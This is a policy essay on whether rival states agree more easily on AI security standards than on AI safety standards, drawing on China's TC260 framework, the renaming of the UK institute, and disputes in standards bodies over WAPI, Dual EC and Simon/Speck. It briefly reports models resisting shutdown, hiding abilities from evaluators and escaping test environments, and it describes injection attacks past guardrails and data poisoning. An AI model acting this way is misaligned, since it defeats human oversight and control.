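Anyone translating *anquan* into English has to choose between "safety" and "security". Both words appear on the cover of China's best-known document on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The Chinese version uses *anquan* for both the "security" in the committee's name and the "safety" in the title. The committee's own English text of the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has "safety" in the title, but the lawyer Liza Mark translated it as "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024).

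The choice matters because Framework 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025, covers so much. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and point out that *anquan* can cover everything from a model's cybersecurity to control of politically sensitive content. TC260 comes under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

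TC260 sorted the risks into three classes, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Some risks are inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms, and others come from how people apply it. The third class, which is new, covers wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. TC260 also rates an application's risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

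Sheehan and Singer describe the Chinese Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, and say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. In the framework's first edition, TC260 already worried that AI would disturb the "traditional social order" by changing views on employment, fertility and education. Framework 2.0 also covers the risks that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that humans might lose control of advanced systems. To address loss of control, TC260 suggested circuit breakers for use in extreme situations.

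A standard's title can therefore mislead. Soon after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 invited experts to help draft a national standard for grading AI applications by risk. The grading applies to risks of every kind, but the title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", so a count of China's security standards by title would include the standard.

The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, as reported in Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). The table sorts some of the framework's risks by the definitions of AI security and AI safety used so far.

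| Risk in Framework 3.0 | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| Attackers tamper with training data, or with documents that a model consults in use | AI security |
| Flaws in computing facilities let someone steal or alter a model | AI security |
| A model invents facts | AI safety |
| An algorithm treats people unfairly | AI safety |
| A model deceives its evaluators or refuses users' instructions | AI safety |
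| False or biased training data upsets a model's values and may lead it to produce illegal information | AI safety and control of content |
| Certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services | Trade and foreign policy |

American and Chinese experts could probably agree on the first two rows, which resemble the threats in Western catalogues, but not on the last. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and an American delegation would hardly accept a text that treated that policy as a threat to AI security. Yet TC260 put the risk in the last row in the same subsection as stolen model weights, under computing facilities and the operating environment.

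Values can even affect the description of an attack. The injection attacks in Framework 3.0 include malicious instructions that lead a model past its guardrails to produce illegal information. The technique is much the same everywhere, but what counts as illegal differs. If a user tricks a Chinese chatbot into describing the events of 1989, the Chinese developer has suffered a successful attack, whereas an American developer would see an ordinary question and answer. To write a common clause, the drafters would have to refer to "output that the developer has prohibited", which again leaves the purpose unspecified.

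Chinese officials don't seem to separate security and safety much when they talk about testing. In China National Radio's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails. All three tests would look familiar to an American security specialist, but the two sides would disagree about what the guardrails should block.

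Some of the safety material, however, looks surprisingly easy for rival states to agree on. TC260 describes models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems, and it wants AI to remain under human control. Many Western safety researchers have the same worries. Chinese and American officials may disagree about almost everything a model should say and still both want to be able to turn it off. Loss of control may therefore be less divisive than fairness, and perhaps than some of what TC260 classifies as security.

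It is uncertain how far the framework predicts China's behaviour in ISO. Framework 2.0 isn't legally binding, and Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese ministries, developers and standards bodies. Chinese experts in SC 27, the ISO and IEC security committee, work on English texts with defined terms, so the double meaning of *anquan* causes less trouble there. The double meaning matters more in a summit declaration, where each government translates a short, general text for its own public.

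### The older dispute at the United Nations

Governments were arguing at the UN over what security meant long before they turned to AI. The United States and its allies spoke of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data from intrusion. Russia and China preferred "information security", which also covered the content those networks carried. In September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct for information security. States that accepted it would have promised to help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability.

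Western governments saw this as an excuse for censorship. Both sides could call for a more secure internet and mean opposite things by it. If a banned newspaper ran a website, one side would want to protect it from government hackers, while the other would consider the website itself a security threat.

Diplomats got further when they avoided both terms. A UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote instead about the use of "information and communications technologies". In 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under two of them, states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and should not harm the systems of its computer emergency teams. The experts agreed on particular acts without settling what security was. Governments have not always kept to these norms, but they can argue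 about whether a particular attack broke one.

### Two governments drop the word "safety"

The British government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The institute also got a new team to work with the Home Office on research into the criminal misuse of AI, according to the UK government. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security from the start.

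Kyle used "security" to mean protecting people from criminals who use AI, which is not what it means in an AI security standard. A fraudster can have a chatbot write convincing emails without attacking the chatbot. The British government's earlier definition of AI safety, which Rough gives as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate", would have covered all of Kyle's examples.

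The new name made it easier to leave some subjects out. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told the Commons that deciding what counts as bias and discrimination was not central to the institute's work. He said the department dealt with this elsewhere, for instance through a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Critics thought more than the name had changed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The article contrasts Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" with the department's statement that bias would no longer be a focus. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure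 from the original mandate.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the change on security grounds. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using advanced AI in defence. It argued that this could threaten national security because the models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own.

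If the institute had never done much on bias, as its chair implied, the critics may have overstated what it lost, but they are right that the choice was political. Kyle's list includes fraud as a security matter but not discrimination, and no technical definition of security would draw the line there. A minister might understandably want to avoid arguments about bias and speech. That supports the view that "security" is the less contentious label, but only because the government had moved the contentious subjects elsewhere.

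Talk of values still surrounded the institute's work after it was renamed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the democratic world had to rally together to maintain its lead in AI and protect "freedom, openness, and opportunity". That gives allies a reason to cooperate on security, but China could hardly endorse it, even though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration on safety.

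The American case is similar but is weaker evidence about the word "security". In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the *AI Governance Handbook* records. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but in the same announcement he promised that the centre would make sure commercial AI met national security standards.

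### Is it the narrow rule or the vague word?

People who say that security is less a matter of values may mean that experts from rival states disagree less about a narrow technical rule, such as the daily fingerprint check. Or they may have noticed that governments readily endorse "security" in general, perhaps because each interprets the word differently. These are Sunstein's two kinds of agreement. Making a text more specific should do little harm if the experts really agree on the rule, but it will expose the disagreement if governments agree only on the word.

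Researchers could test this without access to a real committee by giving American and Chinese experts the clause "the developer shall prevent unauthorised manipulation of the model's output" and 20 short cases. The cases would include a user getting a chatbot to discuss a banned subject, a rival company training its own model on the chatbot's answers, and a government ordering a secret change. Each expert would decide alone whether the clause covered each case. An American and a Chinese expert who gave the same answer in 19 cases would share an understanding of the clause, while 11 matches would be little better than the ten expected if both had tossed coins. The researchers could then repeat the exercise with the fingerprint check in place of the clause.

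The experiment would also need safety clauses that are just as narrow. One might require a developer to report the share of sepsis cases its model misses, separately for patients over and under 65. The clause sets no limit on missed cases, so experts can accept it without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. If they agreed on it as readily as on the fingerprint check, the advantage would come from the rules being narrow, not from their being about security.

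There is already some evidence for that. ISO and IEC have published documents on measuring and treating bias, despite the doubts that Roberts and Ziosi heard about standardising fairness. Labelling AI-generated content is mostly a matter of speech, yet China and the EU have arrived at similar rules for different reasons. China has put labelling standards into effect, and the EU's AI Act contains a duty to mark such content. The Chinese authorities want control over the information people see, while the EU presents its rule as a matter of transparency.

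If China adopted the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 as a national standard with the same threats and defences, that would suggest real agreement about security in the narrow sense. If the Chinese version added illegal output or foreign export controls to the list of threats, that would show that the international text had left out a point of disagreement. Comments from the American and Chinese standards bodies on earlier drafts would show whether anyone had tried and failed to include these subjects, but ISO and IEC don't publish those comments.

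## When have rival states failed to agree on security standards?

Rival states have failed to agree on security standards that would have required them to rely on one country's technology, or on that country's assurance that the technology was sound. ISO and IEC members rejected China's security system for wireless networks in 2006, and their joint security subcommittee, SC 27, dropped two ciphers designed by America's NSA in 2018. Rivalry only partly explains these failures, since SC 27 has also published several Chinese ciphers, and the best-known opponents of the NSA ciphers came from countries allied with the United States.

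### WAPI and the vote of 2006

Anyone within range can pick up a Wi-Fi signal, so a wireless network has to encrypt its traffic and check who is connecting. The original method, WEP, turned out to be easy to break, and two standards competed to replace it. IEEE, the US-based engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, developed 802.11i, and IWNCOMM, a company in Xi'an, developed the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI).

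China first tried to impose WAPI by law. In May 2003 it issued two standards that were to become compulsory that December. It then postponed the deadline to June 2004, according to a timeline from ANSI, and published a list of Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to take as production partners. An American company would have needed the help of a possible competitor to sell a wireless laptop in China. The US government protested at cabinet level, and in April 2004 China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and revise the standard, according to the US Trade Representative's office.

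China next took WAPI to ISO and IEC as an amendment to the international Wi-Fi standard. The ballot ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), and members voted on 802.11i at the same time. The American side, in the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006), urged members to approve at most one of the amendments because they changed the same text in contradictory ways. More than 500 engineers from about 30 countries had worked on 802.11i, and people already owned over 200 million devices that could use it. WAPI didn't work with existing equipment, and outside cryptographers couldn't check it for flaws because China had not disclosed its algorithms.

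Chinese officials replied that Wi-Fi still had security loopholes and that Intel dominated IEEE. *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, a blog post from the week after the ballot, quotes a letter in which China accused IEEE of breaking ISO's rules by campaigning against WAPI during the vote.

Eight of 25 members (32 per cent) voted for China's WAPI encryption system, which needed 75 per cent, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). InformationWeek reports 22 per cent support for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i. The figures may differ because ISO and IEC apply one test to participating members and another to all votes. Some members commented that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its algorithms. New Zealand voted for 802.11i but thought parts of WAPI might be valuable later, and IEEE offered to work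 with China on combining the two. The Chinese standards group behind WAPI called that hypocritical, saying it meant approving a flawed American system and then repairing it with Chinese technology.

The dispute has continued for twenty years. China proposed WAPI again in October 2009, this time as an alternative security mechanism. In 2017 the chair of IEEE 802, the committee responsible for network standards, wrote to a Chinese official about a stand-off that had begun around 2012. China would call an IEEE standard insecure, and IEEE would reply that it knew of no specific defect and ask for details. Both sides were frustrated.

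By 2022 the arguments had become detailed. That year the IEEE 802.11 Working Group answered China's objections to a new edition of the Wi-Fi standard. China wanted the user's device and the access point to authenticate each other directly. IEEE replied that they already could, because the separate authentication server that worried China was optional. China also cited a paper by the researcher Mathy Vanhoef on design flaws that had been in Wi-Fi since 1997, and asked ISO to postpone the ballot. IEEE answered that its next revision, to which Vanhoef had contributed, already dealt with the flaws. It rejected nearly all the comments, but accepted one about a lost message that could leave the two devices out of sync, which both sides agreed was not a security problem.

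The standards still went ahead. In July 2026 IEEE 802.1 reported that members had voted six to none, with ten abstentions, to send another network standard to its final ballot, although China had objected to its reliance on MACsec, an IEEE encryption method. A 2025 ballot had a similar result, with eight votes to none and ten abstentions. China evidently objected without voting no. ISO and IEC can therefore publish a security standard while rival states still disagree about whether it is secure.

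### A random number generator with a possible trapdoor

In another case the members agreed, and many later regretted it. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys and read the messages. In 2003 SC 27 was well into drafting a standard for generating them. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015). The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement taken from an unfinished American standard. The replacement included an NSA algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. ISO and IEC published their standard in 2005 with Dual EC in it.

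Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. At each step it multiplies *s* by *Q* to produce an output, and multiplies *s* by *P* to produce the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*,

so that person can turn an output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows.

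If *Q*, *P* and *s* were ordinary numbers, say 5, 15 and 7, the output would be 35 and the next secret would be 105. Someone who knew that *P* is three times *Q* could find the next secret by multiplying the output by 3. With ordinary numbers, anybody can find the 3 by division, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with points on a suitable curve. The algorithm also cuts some bits off each output, and an attacker has to guess them. Cutting 16 bits leaves only 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

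If someone picks *P* and *Q* at random, nobody knows *d* and the trapdoor can't be used. In October 2004, John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for a random private key. Whoever held that private key could calculate *d*. Johnson added that *Q* could also be generated another way, but that the NSA had ruled this out and did not allow Johnson to discuss it publicly.

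Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible trapdoor in 2007, but NIST kept the algorithm. Opinion changed in September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The New York Times took them to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 warned users in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013) and began a review. The following April, NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. ISO and IEC issued a correction to their standard the same year. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Random bit generation* (2025) lists the algorithm's removal among the main changes from the 2011 edition.

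The case that the NSA kept the private key is strong, because the agency chose the algorithm's points in secret and resisted an obvious way to remove the suspicion, though nobody outside the agency has shown that it did. Members of SC 27 agreed to the algorithm within about two years of seeing it, and they would have been better off contesting it in 2003.

### Simon and Speck

The members were more willing to contest the NSA's next proposal. In October 2014 the American delegation asked SC 27 to add Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA had published in 2013, to a standard on lightweight cryptography, which lists ciphers for devices with little computing power. Four countries answered the first call for views. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them.

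So a rival sided with America at the start, while allies opposed it. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn 2017, Reuters) reported that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked why anyone should use algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO standards a few years earlier. Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said trust in American government participants was now "non-existent".

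Designers of a new cipher normally publish a rationale explaining which attacks they tried and why those attacks should fail. The NSA's designers, who were also editing the amendment, told a meeting in 2015 that this wasn't their job. They supplied a document in 2017, but its security section mostly cited analyses other researchers had already published.

The opponents' technical complaint was about the ciphers' security margins. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack leaves unbroken. If an attack breaks 41 rounds out of 50, the margin is 18 per cent. The NSA put the margins of Simon and Speck at around 30 per cent on average and over 25 per cent in every case. Experts in SC 27 combined other figures in the NSA's document and found margins of at most about 18 per cent for any version of Speck, and between 12.5 and 27.8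 per cent for all but the smallest version of Simon. The designers replied that one of those figures had been deliberately pessimistic, and cut it from 50 per cent to 25. That may well have been true, but by then the designers were asking sceptics to take the correction on trust.

The delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about every attack that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The editors declined to answer in the meeting. After the project had ended, the agency said in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. Such an assurance might have helped earlier, but only with people who believed it.

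As concessions, the NSA first withdrew the versions that encrypt data in blocks of 48 bits, then every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. The national bodies voted three times, with 15 to 8 in favor in early 2017, 15 to 7 later that year and 14 to 8 in early 2018. The project needed a two-thirds majority to advance, so the first and third ballots each fell one vote short. When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. SC 27 later ratified the cancellation.

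The NSA puts the threshold at an "effective" 75 per cent, probably because a proposal fails at the later enquiry stage if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. Nearly a third were against even in the best of the three ballots, so the proposal would have failed at enquiry even if it had won the committee vote.

A different ISO/IEC committee published both ciphers later in 2018, for use in radio-frequency tags. The working group said that the cancellation was not a judgement on the quality of the algorithms. Few people claimed to have found a back door, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that there was one (*Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, 2018). The NSA lost because it couldn't persuade enough people that they didn't have to take its word that the ciphers were secure.

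### How China's ciphers got through

In the same year, SC 27 published standards that included China's SM2 and SM9 digital signature schemes and its SM3 hash function. It added the SM4 cipher in 2021. These algorithms come from a government that many members distrust at least as much as they distrust the NSA.

SM4 first came before ISO as the cipher in WAPI, which the members rejected in 2006. China had kept the cipher secret until January of that year, three months into the ballot. The members accepted SM4 itself in 2021.

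By 2021 anybody could examine SM4, and cryptographers had been doing so since its release. The standard also lists it alongside other block ciphers, including the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual choice in Western products, so an American bank can follow the standard without using SM4. WAPI, by contrast, would have required incompatible changes to Wi-Fi itself, and the government backing it had recently tried to decide which companies could sell the equipment.

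ISO and IEC's approval of SM4 can do some harm to foreign companies, because it makes it easier for China to defend a requirement to use the cipher at home under World Trade Organization rules. American companies might still prefer that requirement to WAPI, since they can add a published cipher to a product without a Chinese partner.

Simon and Speck would also have been optional entries in a list, and the NSA says researchers had written more than 70 papers about their security. It is less clear what set them apart from the SM algorithms. The NSA had a recent scandal in the same committee, SC 27, over Dual EC, and its editors antagonised people who asked ordinary technical questions. China had no comparable scandal there. If that made the difference, delegates were judging countries more by their past conduct in the committee than by whether they were friends or foes.

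### One text, separate certificates

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, set out how to evaluate the security of a product such as a firewall or a smart card. The manufacturer states what the product protects against, a laboratory examines the design and tries to break the product's security, and a national authority issues a certificate. China has adopted the text as a national standard, so it shares the method with its rivals.

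China and the United States do not accept each other's security evaluations of products. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's certificates, and around 30 countries now take part in the arrangement, but China does not. It may never have wanted to join, since evaluation lets a government inspect foreign products before they reach its networks. Membership would also require American agencies to accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that a firewall had no hidden weakness, and Chinese agencies to accept American findings.

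Even the members don't fully trust each other's evaluations. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition mainly to fairly shallow evaluations and to products tested against requirements they had written together. A government can insist on its own evaluation when it wants a deeper examination.

China has also used certification to control its market. In 2008 it announced compulsory testing for 13 types of security product. Foreign governments objected, partly because companies feared having to reveal source code, and China eventually limited the rule to products its own government bought. The two sides agreed on the methods of evaluation but disagreed about who would do the testing and what the testers could see.

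### What makes a security standard contentious

Four features recur in these disputes: the standard names one side's technology, leaves room for a hidden back door, determines who can sell, or obliges a country to accept a rival's test results. General guidance normally does none of these.

| Standard or arrangement | One side's technology | Room for a back door | Decides who may sell | Relies on a rival's tests | Result |
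|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | Yes | Yes, with secret algorithms | Yes, under China's 2003 rules | No | Rejected in 2006 |
| Dual EC | Yes | Yes | No | No | Accepted in 2005, later removed |
| Simon and Speck | Yes | Suspected | No | No | Cancelled in SC 27 in 2018 |
| SM algorithms | Yes | Possible, but open to examination | No | No | Accepted from 2018 |
| Common Criteria, text | No | No | No | No | Accepted, and adopted by China |
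| Common Criteria, recognition | No | No | Partly | Yes | China outside |

The pattern holds in the most extreme cases. WAPI had three of the four features and was rejected by a wide margin, and the text of the Common Criteria had none and was approved. The pattern is weaker for the cases in between. Dual EC and the SM algorithms were both approved although each was one country's technology, so that feature alone is not enough to cause a dispute. A possible back door isn't enough either unless people suspect one, and too few suspected one in Dual EC in 2005.

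Agreement seems to depend partly on whether a sceptical country can check the technology for itself and whether it can decline to use it. Countries could do both with China's ciphers, but neither with WAPI when the ballot opened. Simon and Speck were easy to decline but only partly open to checking, which fits the narrow votes. Nobody outside the NSA could check how it had chosen the points in Dual EC, which was the part that mattered, but the algorithm attracted little attention because it was one of several.

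This explanation is based on a few famous disputes, and routine work between rivals is less well documented. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) reports that people who work in standards bodies often find Chinese participants constructive and say that weak proposals made to please Beijing mostly fail. The pattern also concerns conflict, and can't be used to predict how long a text will take. The EU's draft prEN 18282 has run late even though neither China nor the United States votes on it.

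### Where AI security could divide rivals

ISO/IEC 27090 avoids all four features, and a developer can follow it with any country's products. Rival states should find more lists of threats just as acceptable. They should also accept a logging clause that requires a hospital to record who changed its triage model and when, as long as the hospital may choose the software and keep the records itself.

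Rival states should find it easy to agree on patching standards, unless the standards specify who must be told about a flaw first. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. An American delegation would be very unlikely to accept a similar international clause, because Chinese agencies could exploit a flaw before the developer had fixed it.

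Model signing is likely to be harder. A developer signs a finished model's fingerprint with a private key, and the hospital uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the model in transit. The drafters could avoid one argument by permitting several signature schemes, since SC 27's catalogue already includes Chinese and Western ones. But the hospital also needs to know that the public key belongs to the developer, and it normally relies on an organisation that issues certificates to confirm this. If the standard named American issuers, Chinese developers would need an American organisation's approval to sell their models abroad. Listing issuers from both countries would let either government pressure its own issuer to certify a false key.

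AI agents raise the same identification problem more often. An agent that books appointments or makes payments has to prove whom it is acting for, and a bank in another country has to decide whether to accept that proof. China and IEEE have argued for years over how a laptop and an access point should identify each other, and the dispute was still going on in July 2026. It concerns networks, so it doesn't show that rival states will clash over agents. But whoever ran a register of trusted agents could decide which companies' agents did business, and China's list of WAPI partners raised the same concern.

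Rival states should have little difficulty agreeing on a standard for protecting model weights against criminals, because ordinary access controls and encryption provide much of the protection needed. A standard for protecting them against foreign intelligence services would be harder to agree on, since the likely attackers' governments would sit on the committee. The strongest defences may also depend on chips that keep a model encrypted in memory while it runs. American companies design many of these chips and the US has export controls, so requiring them could exclude Chinese developers, who might not trust the chips anyway. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed.

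Export controls can keep experts from talking to each other. Kerry writes that American restrictions on Huawei made US companies unsure whether they could take part in standards work alongside it. The government later changed the rules to allow this, but participants in standards work told Kerry that some uncertainty remained. Company lawyers would be more worried about a discussion of how to protect American model weights from Chinese spies.

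Mutual recognition of security tests for AI looks least promising. To test whether a triage model resists poisoning, a laboratory may need the weights, the training data and details of the developer's defences. Few American or Chinese developers would give all that to a laboratory in the other country. The two countries could more plausibly agree on the test and each run it at home, as they already do with the Common Criteria.

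## Does agreement come at the price of content?

The two finished AI security standards, EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, leave companies to decide how strong their defences should be. This is likely because nobody yet knows how to set a pass mark for many AI defences, and because the committees were writing for every kind of organisation at once. Rivalry between states is probably not the main reason, since EN 304 223, the European standard, also leaves this decision to companies, and neither the United States nor China voted on it.

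### Why easy agreement may mean an easy text

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law noticed that states mostly kept their treaties, although hardly anyone punished those that didn't. They concluded that punishment mattered little. They blamed violations on unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or events outside the government's control, so the remedy was usually to help the state comply.

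Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. The member attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent and fifteen in a district that hasn't, and hears equally few mistakes in both. The member can't conclude that rehearsals waste money without knowing how hard the music was, because the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn.

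States choose which treaties to sign, so perhaps they keep their promises because they promise little. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Two nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union required little of either government. In their first talks, the two sides froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers at a time when the Americans weren't building any. The next agreement, SALT II, left room for each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent.

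The other half of the argument is that states avoid deep treaties because the deeper the commitment, the more each side gains by cheating. In a worked example, two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them equally. A threat to raise tariffs again for two rounds is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to raise them forever can protect a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The figures depend on invented payoffs, but in general, states unwilling to punish each other will tend to sign shallow agreements.

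Exceptions include the treaties around the end of the Cold War that cut weapons sharply without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was disappearing anyway, so nobody can tell how many weapons it would have kept. Their better evidence is from trade, where governments tightened the rules and made it much easier to retaliate against violators.

Only part of this argument applies to AI security. A state benefits from protecting its own systems whatever its rival does, so fear of being cheated shouldn't deter it from accepting a demanding standard. Downs and colleagues exclude coordination problems from their argument about punishment. Their warning about undemanding agreements still applies, though. Agreement between rival states on a security standard is good news only if the standard makes somebody more secure, and finding out requires reading what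 it says.

A standard can also be shallow without being thin. For example, a clause that requires developers to publish an address for reporting flaws isn't thin, because it is easy to test, but it is shallow if every developer already has one.

### When a wide membership weakens a text

Many people assume that an agreement must get weaker as more countries join. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains where the idea comes from. Suppose eleven countries differ in how much they want to cut pollution, and they vote by simple majority on one shared limit. The sixth-keenest country is in the middle, so its preferred limit wins. If only the five keenest countries join, the third-keenest is in the middle and the limit is stricter.

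The result depends on every country having the same limit. Suppose two countries on a shared sea want deep cuts and a third wants shallow ones. If each country can have its own limit, the first two have no reason to relax theirs to attract the third, because the third would rather its neighbours polluted less.

In one of Gilligan's examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four reduces the total to about 3.5, and one that includes the fifth reduces it to about 2.2. The four cut their own pollution further when the fifth joins because they get something in return. To keep the model simple, Gilligan assumes that a treaty fails if any invited country refuses it, which is seldom true of real treaties. This means that no country in the model can stay out and benefit from the others' cuts.

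Gilligan allows that the purpose of some agreements is to set a single common policy, and a technical standard seems to be one of them. Suppose a draft requires every model to undergo a fixed number of days of attack testing. Of the 55 countries in SC 27, the most reluctant will accept at most one day, the next two days, and so on up to 55. Under the ISO and IEC voting rules, the draft needs 42 votes if every country votes, so the longest requirement that can pass is 14 days. If the 20 most willing countries voted alone under the same rules, they could agree on 41 days.

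The larger committee could avoid this by writing levels into the text, with perhaps five days of testing for a model that sorts a hospital's post and 40 for one that ranks its emergency patients. A government that would never impose 40 days on all its developers might still vote for a text that included 40 days as an option. The Common Criteria, whose text the United States and China both use, work roughly this way, defining seven levels of evaluation from which governments and customers choose. So a committee that includes rivals can publish precise requirements, as long as it doesn't apply the same one to everybody.

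Evidence from treaties partly supports the view that weaker content makes agreement easier. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that fewer countries ratified those with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, while offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes attracted members. If standards committees behave similarly, precise numerical requirements would lose votes, but monitoring provisions would not.

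That comparison is loose, because a treaty binds governments and an ISO standard is voluntary. The data also leave out negotiations that never produced a treaty, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. But they quote a case from Downs and colleagues in which governments around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. This was the same regional effort that made Haas hopeful about experts. The scientists may well have brought hostile governments together, but that didn't strengthen the text.

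### What developers must do under EN 304 223

ETSI's standard has 72 provisions under 13 principles. The table sorts them by verb and uses "both" for provisions that contain "shall" and "should".

| Principle, by subject | Shall | Should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Secure design | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
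| 5. Protecting assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11. Updates | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Nearly two thirds of the provisions are pure requirements, and an auditor could check some of them in minutes. Developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and release fingerprints of the model components they supply. The company that runs the system must tell users before it updates a model.

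All six supply chain provisions are requirements. A company that builds on a model somebody else has released must rerun the evaluations itself. It may use a component that is badly documented or secured, for instance because nobody else sells one, but it must explain why in writing, assess the risk, add other safeguards and share the explanation with users. An auditor can confirm that the explanation exists but has little basis for calling it bad.

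The provisions on human responsibility are much softer. ETSI only recommends that developers make a system's outputs easy to assess and build in ways for people to oversee it. The only requirement is that a company relying on human oversight to control a risk must have technical measures that make the oversight work. A developer could avoid that requirement by not relying on oversight.

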